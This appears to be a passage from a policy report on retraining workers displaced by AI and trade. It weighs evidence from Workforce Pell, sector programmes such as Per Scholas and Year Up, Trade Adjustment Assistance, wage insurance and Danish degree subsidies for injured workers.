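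### Federal grants for courses of eight to 15 weeks

Until 1 July 2026, Pell grants were available only for programmes of at least 15 weeks and 600 hours, which excluded many courses a displaced worker might take. Under a scheme called Workforce Pell, the grants can now also pay for courses of eight to 15 weeks, short enough to fit within the 26 weeks for which most states pay unemployment benefits.

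The scheme has started slowly. The day before it opened, only 12 states had worked out how colleges should apply (Nadworny, 2026, *'Workforce Pell' kicks off, but colleges find that few programs qualify*). By the end of August, the government had approved an emergency medical technician course in Iowa and a medical assistant course in Indiana, and dozens more were awaiting approval (Hollingsworth, 2026, *As Pell grants expand, students see openings to afford short-term job training*).

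She describes a 26-year-old bartender who took an eight-week nursing assistant course in North Carolina. The registration fee was $255, but the student also paid for scrubs, a background check and an exam, and worked half her usual hours. For many short courses, the lost pay will matter more than the tuition. The size of a Pell grant depends on family income, typically from about two years earlier, so a clerk who has just lost a $48,000 job may look better off on the form than she is.

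Congress attached three tests to the new grants. At least 70% of students must complete the course within one and a half times its normal length. At least 70% of those who complete it must have a job 180 days later. Tuition and fees must not exceed "value-added earnings". These are the median earnings of former students three years after they finish, adjusted for local prices, minus 150% of the federal poverty line for one person.

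These tests can exclude courses that most students abandon or that cost far more than the resulting jobs could justify. They don't measure whether a course made a difference, because none of them uses a control group. The hypothetical technician course that raised employment by two percentage points would pass the first two tests, while the course in the depressed town, which raised it by 15 points, would fail the second. A 70% placement rate isn't unusual. Jacobs and Canedy report that 70% of recent WIOA participants had a job within a year of leaving, and very few of them had received training.

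The earnings test has the same weakness despite its name. The poverty line for one person was $15,650 in 2025, so the law would subtract $23,475. If a course's former students earn a median of $31,000, their "value-added earnings" are $7,525, and the college may charge up to that amount. The calculation leaves out what they earned before the course. If every student had left a $31,000 job to enrol, the course would have added nothing to their pay and would still pass. The clerk could count as a success even if their pay fell from $48,000 to $31,000.

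States could learn more about how a course affects earnings at little cost. When a course has more applicants than places, the college could admit students by lottery, and the state could use its unemployment insurance records to compare the earnings of those admitted with the earnings of those turned away. Under the present rules, a college that wants to protect its funding has a reason to recruit people who would soon find work without the course, and to discourage a 58-year-old who might need it more.

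## Sector programmes: Project QUEST, Per Scholas, Year Up and WorkAdvance

In randomised trials, a few American training programmes have raised earnings by several times the average gain of about $1,000 a year. Nearly all of them are sector programmes, which train people for one industry, plan the course with its employers, screen applicants and help graduates find jobs. The best known are Per Scholas, which began in New York; Project QUEST, in San Antonio; and Year Up, which operates in several large cities. Copies of these programmes have often failed, so it matters which part of the model produces the gains and whether it would work for a displaced worker in mid-career.

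### From application to job at Per Scholas

Per Scholas is a nonprofit that trains low-income adults for jobs in IT support, free of charge. To be admitted, the displaced bookkeeping clerk would need a high school diploma or its equivalent. In the programme's first trial, she would also have had to score at tenth-grade level, roughly that of a 15-year-old, in English and maths. Staff then look for people who are likely to finish the course and do well in IT but couldn't easily find a job without it, according to the *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that paid for some of the long-term research on these programmes. Staff could therefore reject the clerk if they thought she could easily find a job without the training. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs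 Work?* that compulsory interviews and sessions before enrolment also test applicants' motivation.

Local employers help decide what Per Scholas teaches. In its early years, the programme got to know many of them through its recycling centre for old computers, and they also held mock interviews and came to its job fairs. This contact helps the programme keep up as jobs change. In the early 2000s it taught computer repair and refurbishment, and by the 2010s it had moved to a wider range of IT skills.

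The technical course lasts 15 weeks. In the first trial it took 30 to 35 hours a week and prepared trainees for the A+ certificate, which employers across the industry accept as proof that someone can maintain computers and troubleshoot networks. Trainees also practised interviews and learned to manage their time.

Sector programmes also help with problems outside the classroom, such as a sick parent or a broken-down car, that can cause trainees to drop out. Per Scholas offers individual coaching and support services. Some programmes also provide social workers, weekly cash payments and help with childcare, transport and food, according to *Sectoral Employment Programs as a Path to Quality Jobs*, an evidence summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

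When trainees finish, staff recommend them to employers they know. In the second trial, staff also kept in touch with trainees after they started work, coached them towards promotion and helped those who lost their jobs find new ones quickly. The programme costs about $8,000 per participant in 2025 dollars, less than the $13,000 average for the programmes in Anthropic's review.

### The trials and their latest results

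The table shows the latest result for each programme. The effects are estimated for everyone offered a place, including people who dropped out. The dollar figures come from different years, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Programme | People in the trial | Latest year measured | Effect on yearly earnings | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, second trial | 700 | 10th | +5% ($1,971), not significant | $8,000 |
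| Other three WorkAdvance providers | 1,874 | 7th | No significant gain at any of them | Up to $7,500, after subtracting the cost of services the control group used |
| Year Up | 2,544 | 7th | +30% ($8,251) | $28,290, of which employers paid $16,700 |
| Project QUEST | 410 | 14th | +15% to 20% (about $6,000) in years 9–14, not significant in the last two | $14,400 |

The first trial of Per Scholas randomly assigned 443 adults. In the second year, those offered a place earned $19,343, which was 32% more than the control group. They had earned less during the course, so their gain over the two years was about 15% and not statistically significant. The figures came from interviews with only 78% of the sample.

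For the second trial, researchers used official earnings records for 700 adults who applied between 2011 and 2013. In years seven and eight, people offered a place earned over $5,000 a year more than the control group, a gain of 14% to 15%. The gain shrank to $2,486 in year nine and $1,971 in year ten, neither statistically significant. The p-value that Arnold Ventures reports for year ten implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about $3,600 to a gain of about $7,600. The trial therefore can't show whether the benefit has ended or continues at its earlier size.

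The gap narrowed mostly because the control group's earnings rose by about 10% in year nine, while the Per Scholas group's rose by about 1%. Year nine was around 2021, when employers were short of staff, so people without the training may have found it easier to get decent jobs. Even if the earnings gain has ended, it added up to about $42,000 over ten years, several times the programme's cost.

This second trial was part of WorkAdvance, in which the research organisation MDRC tested one model at four providers with 2,564 adults. Across all four, yearly earnings in the second and third years rose by $1,965, or 13%. Per Scholas accounted for much of that, with a gain of $4,877. The other three had no statistically significant effect, with estimates of a $1,532 gain at Towards Employment in Ohio (health care and manufacturing), an $870 gain at Madison Strategies in Tulsa (transport and manufacturing)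 and a $90 loss at St. Nick's Alliance in Brooklyn (environmental clean-up). By the seventh year Per Scholas was still the only provider with a significant gain, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's review of the trial, *Employment and earnings effects of the WorkAdvance demonstration after seven years*.

Year Up has the strongest evidence. It takes 18- to 24-year-olds who have finished high school but are neither studying nor working full time. They train for six months in IT or finance, then spend six months as interns, often at large companies. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Year Up's Original Model* (2026) reports a trial in eight metropolitan areas. In the seventh year, people offered a place earned $35,589, against $27,338 in the control group, and the gain showed no sign of fading. Late in the sixth year, the gain was significant in seven of the eight areas. The programme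 is expensive, but the companies that take interns pay 59% of the cost, and the evaluators put the net benefit to society at $33,884 per person.

Project QUEST helps people take health-care courses, such as nursing, at community colleges. Students must enrol full time and attend weekly counselling, and the programme helps with tuition. Its trial involved 410 adults with an average age of 30, 88% of them women, according to Arnold Ventures' *Long-term 9- and 11-year earnings impacts in the Project QUEST randomized trial*. Participants received support for an average of 23 months and earned less than the control group for the first two years. Their gains became significant in the fourth year. Arnold Ventures' *Project QUEST* (2024) reports gains of about $6,000 a year in years 9 to 14, the longest follow-up of any of these programmes. With only 410 people in the trial, even a gain that large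 could not be distinguished from chance in the last two years. The $14,400 cost figure also leaves out costs to the colleges.

### Better-paid occupations

Katz and colleagues, two of whom worked at MDRC, examined why these programmes raise earnings by reviewing trials of eight providers. Besides the programmes in the table, the review covered a course for medical office jobs in Boston and a partnership of unions and employers in Milwaukee, which each raised second-year earnings by at least 27%. Three of the evaluations had followed people for five years or more, and their earnings gains in the latest year then available ranged from 12% for WorkAdvance to 34% for Year Up.

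Ordinary training seems to help mainly by getting more people into work. WorkAdvance did some of this too. Over the second and third years, people offered a place worked in 0.25 more quarters than the control group, which averaged 5.03, and earned about $3,930 more. If the whole gain had come from the extra quarters of work, they would have paid about $15,700 each. The control group earned about $5,800 per quarter worked, so most of the gain must have gone to people who would have had a job anyway.

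Longer hours explain part of the gain in earnings at some programmes. J-PAL reports that in an early follow-up of Year Up, participants worked 14% more hours a week than the control group and earned 32% more per hour. Higher hourly pay therefore contributed more to the gain, and it also lasted. The effect on employment disappeared within a few years at both Year Up and WorkAdvance, but the effect on earnings remained.

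To find out where the higher pay came from, Katz and colleagues looked up national earnings for the occupations that WorkAdvance participants reported two years after applying. The offer of a place had raised the share working in the target sector from 21% to 45%. It had also moved people into occupations that paid an average of $4,789 (19%) more a year, and into industries that paid $3,372 more. At Per Scholas, the difference in occupational pay was about $12,600. Its graduates in the IT sector most often became computer support specialists, who earned an average of about $49,000 nationally, or network administrators, who earned about $63,000.

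Results at the weaker providers support this explanation. St. Nick's raised the share of people working in its target sector by 11 percentage points, but its pest control and hazardous waste jobs were in industries that paid about the same as those where its other applicants worked, and earnings didn't rise. At Towards Employment, the most common target-sector job was personal care aide, which paid an average of $13,000 a year. A programme can place people in its target sector and still do little for their pay if jobs there pay no better than the ones they would otherwise get.

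Changes of occupation probably don't explain the whole gain from WorkAdvance. In the control group, people in an occupation that paid a dollar more on average earned only 23 cents more themselves. That figure would have to be 56 cents for changes of occupation to explain the whole gain. Some trainees may have found better employers within the same occupation, though errors in classifying people's jobs could also have made the 23-cent estimate too low.

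Katz and colleagues suggest that employers hesitate to pay for this training, despite its value, because a worker can take the certificate to a competitor. If programmes succeed by paying for certificates that firms are reluctant to fund, their gains should last, whereas gains from spotting a temporary shortage would fade as other people trained for the same jobs. Katz and colleagues thought the lasting gains favoured the first explanation. The weaker results for Per Scholas in years nine and ten, which came out later, make a temporary shortage more plausible in IT.

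### What screening contributes

Successful sector programmes turn away most applicants, four in five according to The Stochastic Parrot's article about Anthropic's review. Choosing stronger candidates can't by itself explain the difference between a trial's treatment and control groups, because everyone in both groups had passed the screening before being randomly assigned.

Screening could still contribute to the effect in other ways. It may pick out the people who have most to gain from the course. It may also persuade employers who trust Per Scholas to consider applicants they would normally reject, because they know its graduates have passed its tests. The control group passed the same tests but had nobody to vouch for them.

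Two WorkAdvance providers, Madison Strategies and Towards Employment, at first tried to place about half their participants in jobs before training them. They largely gave this up because the results were disappointing, and nearly everyone who joined later trained first. The later groups gained more from the programme than the early ones, which suggests that the training mattered and that vouching alone was not enough, but the difference could be due to chance.

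None of these trials included people who had failed the screening, so the results can't show what the course would do for those applicants. A programme might admit one applicant in five and raise that person's earnings by $5,000. If it admitted all five and the other four gained nothing, the average gain would fall to $1,000, no better than ordinary training. The rejected applicants might well gain something, but a government that opened such a programme to everyone should not expect the results in the table.

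### Why copies have failed

Year Up developed a less expensive version of its programme, the Professional Training Corps, but it did not reproduce the original's results. A separate trial of that version found no effect on earnings three years after people entered.

Several later health-care programmes have been disappointing. Katz and colleagues list three with courses of six to eight months: one funded by federal grants, one in San Diego and one around Seattle. None had detectably raised earnings after three years. People offered a place got little more training than the control group, who often found courses elsewhere, and the programmes appear to have trained people for lower-paid jobs than Project QUEST did. A fourth programme, at Pima Community College in Arizona, greatly increased the number of people with qualifications but had not raised earnings by the third year. That was probably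 too early to judge it, since Project QUEST had no significant earnings gain at that stage either.

Some copies have worked. A manufacturing programme in Illinois raised second-year earnings by 28%, about as much as the Milwaukee partnership it resembled. But successes are rare. Mark Elliott, who has studied Project QUEST for years, told the San Antonio Report that only five or six American organisations had ever shown significant earnings gains in a trial this rigorous. When many programmes run trials, a few will appear to succeed by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the results of Year Up, which succeeded in several cities, or Per Scholas, which succeeded in two trials. It is a more plausible explanation for Project QUEST's result, which comes from a single small trial.

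Work Shift reports that Roodman and Massenkoff, in their review for Anthropic, attribute the failures partly to the years it takes to win employers' trust and learn to follow local demand for skills. WorkAdvance's results partly fit this explanation. Per Scholas had run sector training for years, while Madison Strategies and Towards Employment were building new programmes. But St. Nick's had ten years' experience of vocational training and did worst. Per Scholas also trained people for the best-paid sector, and four providers are too few to separate the effect of experience from that of the sector.

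These programmes may also be hard to expand. Orrell, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that small programmes give trainees close personal attention and may fail if managers simply enlarge them. Both trials of Per Scholas took place in the Bronx, although the organisation now has six sites. A trial under way at sites outside New York should show whether it has managed to reproduce its programme there.

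### New Orleans, where people without jobs gained most

A smaller trial in New Orleans may be the most relevant to displaced workers. Baird, Engberg and Gutierrez (2021), in *Outcome Mechanisms for Improved Employment and Earnings through Screened Job Training*, studied Career Pathways, a city programme that trained people for advanced manufacturing, health care or IT between 2016 and 2018. Participants were about 40 years old on average, nearly a decade older than those at Per Scholas or Project QUEST.

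The city met employers every quarter to plan the courses. Applicants had to attend an orientation, pass a drug test, show basic literacy and numeracy, and do well in a 45-minute interview about their readiness for work. Staff then randomly offered training to half of those who passed and agreed to take part. Most courses ran for 20 hours a week over two months, usually with the option of two more months.

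The main analysis covers 389 people, for an average of about five quarters after training. Those offered a place earned $436 a quarter more than the control group, a rise of 12% that was only marginally significant. Among people who had no job when they applied, those offered a place earned $1,450 a quarter more than similar people in the control group, who earned $2,604. Their chance of being in work also rose by 10 percentage points, from about 57%. People who already had a job when they applied had no detectable gains.

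The results also differed by field. Being offered a place on a health-care course raised earnings by $1,756 a quarter and the chance of working in a hospital by 32 percentage points. Manufacturing courses had a smaller positive effect. The IT courses had no detectable effect on earnings, and the people offered them became slightly more likely to work in restaurants and bars. The health-care group had only about 100 people and the IT group 112, spread over a few classes, so these results are much less certain than the overall one.

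Baird and colleagues find the result for people without jobs encouraging because earlier studies had found little benefit from federal training for displaced workers. They suggest that those programmes, too, might do better if they screened applicants and worked with employers. They also warn that the comparison with displaced workers is loose, because the trial did not record why applicants were out of work, and the group includes people who had never worked and people who had quit. Their earlier pay was also low, and someone who earns $2,604 a quarter can gain a great deal from a job that would be a steep pay cut for a bookkeeper.

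### What this means for a displaced worker in mid-career

The clerk used to earn $48,000. People offered a place at Per Scholas, one of the most successful programmes in the country, earned an average of $44,765 in the tenth year after applying, counting those with no earnings. Most of its trainees had been earning far less than she had. Participants in the first trial averaged $10,833 in the year before it began. A job in IT support was a large step up for them, but she would be trying to regain her old salary.

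Some of what the programmes offer may also be less useful to a clerk with 15 years at one firm. Per Scholas can get IT employers to consider people they would normally ignore, such as those with no degree and gaps in their work history. The clerk already has references and knows how to behave in an office. She lacks technical skills and industry contacts, which the programme could still supply.

Her age matters most for the longer courses. If she left a call-centre job paying $31,000 a year at 52 to study for two years in a programme like Project QUEST, she would lose $62,000 in pay. If she then gained $6,000 a year from the fourth year onwards, as Project QUEST's participants did, she would be about 65 by the time she recovered that pay. On a 15-week course like the one at Per Scholas, she would lose about $9,000, which she would recover within two years if she then earned $5,000 a year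 more.

It is less clear whether IT support is still a good target. AI can now handle many of the routine requests that beginners on a help desk used to answer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in the two most common jobs among Per Scholas's IT graduates to shrink by around 4% by 2035. Vacancies will still arise, but a newly retrained clerk would be competing for junior posts, and hiring of young workers in AI-exposed occupations has already slowed.

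The trials can't settle the question, because the people in the second Per Scholas trial applied by 2013 and had years of practice before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their earnings show little about the prospects of someone who starts now. The New Orleans IT courses produced no gain even before generative AI, which suggests that the field was never a safe choice by itself. Per Scholas has since added AI training, according to its account in America Forward's *Responding to a Rapidly-Changing Economy*, and it successfully changed its courses once before, when it moved on from computer repair. For the clerk, a better guide is probably whether local employers have hired people from the latest class and for which jobs, and the certificate is a risky choice if they haven't.

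### RAISE US and the cost of a better test

RAISE US, a nonpartisan organisation launched in 2026 to help with the transition to AI, has raised more than $500 million, Work Shift reports. One of its co-chairs, former Republican governor of Indiana Eric Holcomb, has argued that the country should prepare for an AI jobs shock as it would for a natural disaster.

At $8,000 each, $500 million would pay for 62,500 places at a programme like Per Scholas, about twice the number of people it has ever trained. Finding enough experienced staff and employers willing to hire the graduates would then be a bigger constraint than money. Spending it all at once on new programmes would also risk repeating the failures in health care on a larger scale.

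Roodman and Massenkoff recommend a more cautious approach, in which funders rapidly expand one leading programme for a specific group of workers and rigorously measure the results, according to Anthropic's summary of the review. Testing a programme with laid-off office workers in their forties and fifties would fill the largest gap in the evidence.

Such a trial would be affordable. The margin of error in the WorkAdvance results suggests that a trial with about 700 people, the size of the one at Per Scholas, can reliably detect an earnings gain of around $3,700 a year. Detecting half that gain would take about 2,800 people. Training half of them at $8,000 each would cost $11 million, or about 2% of what RAISE US has raised. Displaced workers' pay varies more than that of Per Scholas's applicants, so the trial might need to be two or three times as large, and following people for ten years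 would add to the cost.

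## Long retraining with income support: US Trade Adjustment Assistance and injured workers in Denmark

For most displaced workers, the main cost of two years' full-time study is lost pay. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a US federal programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition, paid for their courses and gave them an income while they studied. Denmark has subsidised degrees for workers whose injuries ended a career in physical work. The best study of each programme found large gains, but the American trainees' advantage disappeared within ten years, and the injured Danes would otherwise have ended up on disability benefits.

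### Who qualified for TAA and what they received

Workers could get TAA only if a group of at least three of them, or their employer, union or state career centre, petitioned the Department of Labor within a year of the layoff (Hyman 2018, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*). An investigator then decided whether the plant, or a firm it supplied or bought from, had lost sales to imports or moved production abroad. If the investigator approved the petition, everyone the plant laid off over a three-year period qualified.

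The bookkeeping clerk would not have qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance, because her employer replaced her with software. Congress first admitted service workers to the program in 2009, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026). After that, she might have qualified if the wholesaler had sent her invoices to an office in Manila instead, though her need for retraining would have been much the same.

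TAA covered up to three years of training, though the vast majority of participants took courses of two years or less. While studying, they could draw unemployment benefits for up to three years, including the usual 26 weeks. From 2001 to 2016, the median cost was about $7,500 a year for training and $15,000 a year for benefits. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) puts total spending between 2009 and 2022 at $9.2 billion for 341,311 workers, or about $27,000 each. That is more than ten times the value of a typical WIOA voucher.

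Participants chose their own courses. About 62% took vocational training, 18% studied at a community college or for a similar credential, and 15% took remedial courses in basic skills. Fewer than 1% trained on the job. Between 2001 and 2007, they most often trained as computer operators, office clerks, transcribing-machine operators, medical assistants and nursing aides. The first three are office jobs, the group that the Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects to lose the most jobs.

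Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reached few of the people it was meant for. Leibenluft cites an estimate that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

### Two evaluations with opposite results

In the most widely cited evaluation, a 2012 report for the Department of Labor, Peter Schochet and co-authors matched TAA participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment insurance but not joined the programme. Participants earned less while they studied, and after four years they had only just caught up with the comparison group. Schochet and co-authors put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites this result, along with three earlier evaluations, as a reason to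 let the programme expire.

Schochet and co-authors acknowledged that four years of follow-up might be too short and that the timing was unlucky. Participants had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, so many finished their courses during the Great Recession, while the people matched to them could look for work when employers were still hiring. TAA may also have attracted the people with the worst prospects, which the records would not show.

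Hyman avoided this last problem by using the fact that some investigators approved far more petitions than others. The department assigned petitions mainly according to how busy each investigator was, so two similar groups of laid-off workers could get different decisions by chance.

Suppose a lenient investigator approves 70% of petitions and a strict one approves 40%, and both handle layoffs at similar furniture factories. Over the next ten years, the workers whose petitions went to the lenient investigator earn an average of $15,000 more. If the additional approvals caused the whole difference, approval raised a worker's earnings over the ten years by an average of $15,000 ÷ 0.3, or $50,000. The same calculation converts the effect of a training offer into the effect of training, but here it gives the effect of approval.

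Investigators also specialised to some extent, so Hyman compared petitions only within the same narrow industry. Within industries, an investigator's leniency was almost unrelated to the workers' age, schooling or earlier pay, as it would be if chance decided who handled each case. The main results cover about 177,000 workers with steady jobs who had earned less than $50,000 a year.

Hyman found that approval raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, after subtracting the roughly $10,000 they gave up while training. Approved workers earned an average of $964 a year less than those whose petitions failed, so a simple comparison of the two groups would not have shown this gain. In areas with high unemployment, approval also made workers about 28 percentage points more likely to switch industry and 20 points more likely to move to another local labour market.

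The two studies disagree partly because Hyman's follow-up is longer. His estimates for the first four years add up to less than $5,000, so an evaluation that stopped after four years would have found little benefit to weigh against the cost.

The $50,000 figure may still be too high, though the direction of the result is more credible than its size. The figure is an average for all approved workers, and Schochet and co-authors estimated that only 25% to 45% of eligible workers took part. If the others gained nothing, participants must have gained an average of $110,000 to $200,000 each over ten years. Gains that large are hard to believe for people who had earned about $27,000 a year, unless take-up was much higher in Hyman's sample.

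### How the gain faded

The table shows Hyman's estimates of the effect of approval on yearly earnings, in 2010 dollars. The last two columns split the workers by whether trainees in their state typically spent more or less time in training than the median.

| Years after the decision | All workers | States with longer training | States with shorter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$8,100 | −$9,400 | −$5,400 |
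| 1 | −$2,700 | −$4,000 | +$500 |
| 2 | +$6,400 | +$4,300 | +$10,000 |
| 3 | +$9,300 | +$7,600 | +$12,400 |
| 4 | +$8,700 | +$7,000 | +$11,700 |
| 5 | +$7,200 | +$6,800 | +$7,700 |
| 6 | +$8,400 | +$9,600 | +$7,000 |
| 7 | +$7,900 | +$9,600 | +$6,300 |
| 8 | +$4,800 | +$5,900 | +$4,200 |
| 9 | +$5,000 | +$5,800 | +$4,300 |
| 10 | +$1,000 | Not given | Not given |

The yearly figures are imprecise. For all workers, only the gains in years six and seven are statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for year ten runs from a loss of about $1,800 to a gain of about $3,800, so the advantage had at least shrunk a great deal by then.

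Hyman's explanation is that the courses taught skills that were in demand at the time but soon went out of date. This is plausible because many people trained for clerical work. If it is right, workers would need to update their skills again within about ten years.

But the gap would also close if the other workers caught up. Hyman attributes about two-thirds of the gain to trainees spending more time in work and the rest to higher wages. The employment gain shrinks as people without training find jobs too, even if the trainees' skills are still useful. In that case TAA sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway, and a second course might add little. The estimates measure only the difference between the groups, so they can't be used to separate the two explanations.

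The yearly estimates only weakly support Hyman's finding that the gain did not fade in states with longer training. A lasting gain would be a good argument for longer courses, but the gain in those states fell from about $9,600 in year seven to $5,800 in year nine, when it was just $1,500 larger than in states with shorter training. Up to year nine, workers in the states with shorter training had gained more in total, about $59,000 compared with $43,000, because they went back to work sooner.

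Gains from training don't always fade. Year Up's gains showed no sign of fading after seven years, and the gain for unemployed Ohioans who enrolled in college grew over ten years. What a course teaches and how strongly local employers are hiring may matter as much as how long the course lasts.

Hyman estimates that TAA's annual return to society was between 0% and 9.1%, depending on how much the taxes that funded it harmed the economy. That is far better than a loss of $53,802 per participant, but the extra taxes trainees paid did not cover the programme's cost.

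### Wage insurance, which pays people to take a job

TAA also offered older workers an alternative to training. From 2009, people aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive wage insurance, a temporary payment that made up half the difference:

yearly payment = 0.5 × (old pay − new pay)

The payments lasted up to two years and could not exceed $10,000 in total, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000. If the clerk had qualified at 52 and moved from $48,000 to a $40,000 job, she would have received $4,000 a year. If she had taken the call-centre job at $31,000, she would have received $8,500 a year and reached the $10,000 limit early in the second year.

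Hyman, Kovak and Leive estimated the effect by comparing people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost theirs just before. Workers aged 49 and 51 at the same closing plant should have similar prospects, so a sudden jump in employment at 50 is probably due to the insurance. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which reduces employment. To remove this effect, the researchers subtracted the change at 50 among workers whose TAA petitions had failed.

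In a sample of 76,500 workers, the researchers found that eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, though the effect faded to zero after four. It also raised earnings over the four years by more than $18,000, or 26%, not counting the insurance payments, mostly because eligible workers went back to work about three months sooner. Eligible workers did not end up in worse jobs, but they were no more likely than ineligible workers to change industry. According to the researchers, the programme paid for itself through higher tax receipts and lower unemployment benefits.

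These results compare wage insurance with an offer of training, because workers just under 50 could still take a TAA course. Some of them were probably in class during the first two years, which would make the older group's employment look better by comparison. Hyman, Kovak and Leive used a model of job search to argue that this does not explain their results. But their follow-up ends after four years, and about nine-tenths of the gain in Hyman's study of training came later than that. Wage insurance clearly gets people back to work faster, but over ten years its advantage over training could shrink or disappear.

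A national programme might also work less well. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for this one, so employers had no reason to take it into account. The researchers' summary, Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), warns that employers might offer lower pay if many applicants had wage insurance.

### The programme's lapse and proposals for workers displaced by AI

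Congress let TAA lapse in 2022, and only workers approved before then can still get help. The second Trump administration has proposed closing it completely.

Members of Congress have since proposed help for workers displaced by AI. On 23 October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026). It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, create a "transition wage" for people who retrain, and test a scholarship scheme. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks if unemployment reached 8.5%. Another Democratic bill, described in Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a trust fund for workers.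 The think tank Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* calls for federal wage insurance for older workers who have to take lower-paid jobs because of AI.

Work Shift reports that Roodman and Massenkoff, in their review for Anthropic, found limited evidence on TAA but thought its approach worth considering for people who demonstrably lose their jobs to AI. They reasoned that it gives people time to recover before job loss leads to something worse.

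Demonstrating what caused a layoff is difficult. Customs records track imports, yet investigators still disagreed so often about which layoffs imports had caused that Hyman could use their disagreements as a natural experiment. Proving that AI caused a layoff would be even harder, especially when companies have reasons to exaggerate its role. Politics also affected decisions on TAA. According to Leibenluft, the government approved none of the 26 petitions filed in the first six years. The approval rate later fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration took a stricter approach.

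Leibenluft therefore argues that most help should go to all displaced workers, whatever the cause, with additional support for those who face unusual harm. This seems the better design because help is most useful soon after a layoff, and a clerk who needs a new occupation gains nothing from waiting while an official determines whether she lost her job because of software or the loss of a customer.

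### Danish workers who could no longer do physical work

A carpenter with a permanently damaged back has to leave the trade even if employers are short of carpenters. *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2025) used Danish records to study what happened when workers like this went to university. Everyone in the study had worked steadily until an accident limited their earnings.

*Changing Tracks* (2023), from the research newsletter Plausibly Exogenous, explains how the study avoided comparing injured workers who chose to study with those who did not. It used Danish rules that give workers with some vocational qualifications, but not others, direct entry to higher education. Qualified carpenters can go straight into a bachelor's programme in construction architecture, while landscape gardeners, who have similar vocational training, would first need another three years of high school.

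The Danish study compares injured workers who had access to degrees with those who did not, much as Hyman's study compares workers with more and less lenient investigators. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have done equally well. That is reasonable for similar trades, but a carpenter with access to a degree might also find it easier than workers in the other group to get a desk job at a builders' merchant without one. That would make degrees look more effective than they were.

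Humlum and colleagues found that degrees moved injured workers from disability benefits into full-time jobs, where they earned 25% more than before their accidents. This is unusually good, since many programmes count it as a success when a worker regains most of her old pay. According to an abstract of the 2023 version, similar workers who did not get a degree ended up entirely on disability benefits.

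Humlum and colleagues calculate that the subsidies pay for themselves four times over. When someone who might have drawn benefits for decades instead works and pays tax, the government can save many times the cost of a degree.

They also conclude that far too few injured workers retrain, especially in middle age. This means that the expected benefits of retraining would have exceeded the costs for many middle-aged workers who did not retrain, even though a 50-year-old may gain less than a 30-year-old.

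Humlum and Plato, in *Reskilling and Resilience*, also found that retraining prevented one case of depression for every three injured workers, and had an equally large effect on their partners' mental health. More partners took jobs, and more couples separated, perhaps because the partners were no longer needed as carers. Together, these mental health and partner benefits were worth 83% as much as the gain in earnings. Most evaluations of retraining measure only earnings and employment, so they may miss these benefits.

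The Danish result can't be applied directly to workers displaced by AI. The injured carpenter could no longer do physical work, but his knowledge of building was still valuable, and the degrees people chose built on such knowledge. A clerk displaced by software is as able to work as before, but her experience has lost some of its value. She could look for a course that uses part of what she knows, such as an accounting degree, though AI may also affect many of the jobs it leads to. She would also give up more earnings by studying, because she can take other work straight away.

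### How much study it takes to recover a loss

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan made the case for long courses in a 2011 proposal, before either the Danish study or Hyman's appeared. They estimated that a displaced worker needs about two academic years of retraining to recover from a 20% loss of earnings, and three years to recover from a 25% loss. These estimates imply that each year of study raises pay by 10% to 12%. They calculated that federal training vouchers covered about a tenth of what long-serving workers would need.

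They recommended long courses only for people with the academic preparation and interest to finish them in well-paid fields, including science and engineering, some health care specialties and the building trades. A worker who struggled with maths at school might do better in a building trade than on an engineering course.

Jacobson and colleagues also criticised how TAA combined training with benefits. Because workers had to train to keep receiving payments, some had a reason to choose an easy course of little value. Those on a valuable course could lose support if they found a job before finishing it. Jacobson and colleagues wanted to encourage people to work full time while studying. They thought wage insurance had the best chance of reducing displaced workers' losses, but proposed retraining because it seemed easier to get through Congress.

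Their case for long courses depends on the gains lasting as long as those from ordinary schooling. Hyman's results are a reason to doubt that they last that long, at least for the kinds of courses TAA participants took.

### Giving up two years' pay at 50 and at 35

Suppose two office workers, aged 50 and 35, have each lost a job paying $48,000 a year and plan to retire at 67. Both could start work at once for $36,000, or study full time for two years. At the rate that Jacobson and colleagues' estimates imply, the course would raise their annual pay by about $7,500, to $43,500.

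Each gives up $72,000 in pay, which takes nearly ten years to recover. After the course, the 50-year-old has 15 working years left, enough to earn an extra $112,500, and the 35-year-old has 30, enough to earn an extra $225,000.

The table gives each worker's overall gain or loss, before tax, with future amounts discounted by 3% a year. It assumes the government pays $7,500 a year for the course and, in the second row, also $15,000 a year in income support, as TAA typically did. The last column shows the gain or loss if the increase in pay ends after eight years of work, roughly as Hyman found.

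| | Aged 50, gain lasts | Aged 35, gain lasts | Either age, gain ends after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, without income support | +$15,500 | +$69,700 | −$19,300 |
| Worker, with income support | +$44,200 | +$98,400 | +$9,400 |
| Worker and government combined | +$1,200 | +$55,300 | −$33,600 |

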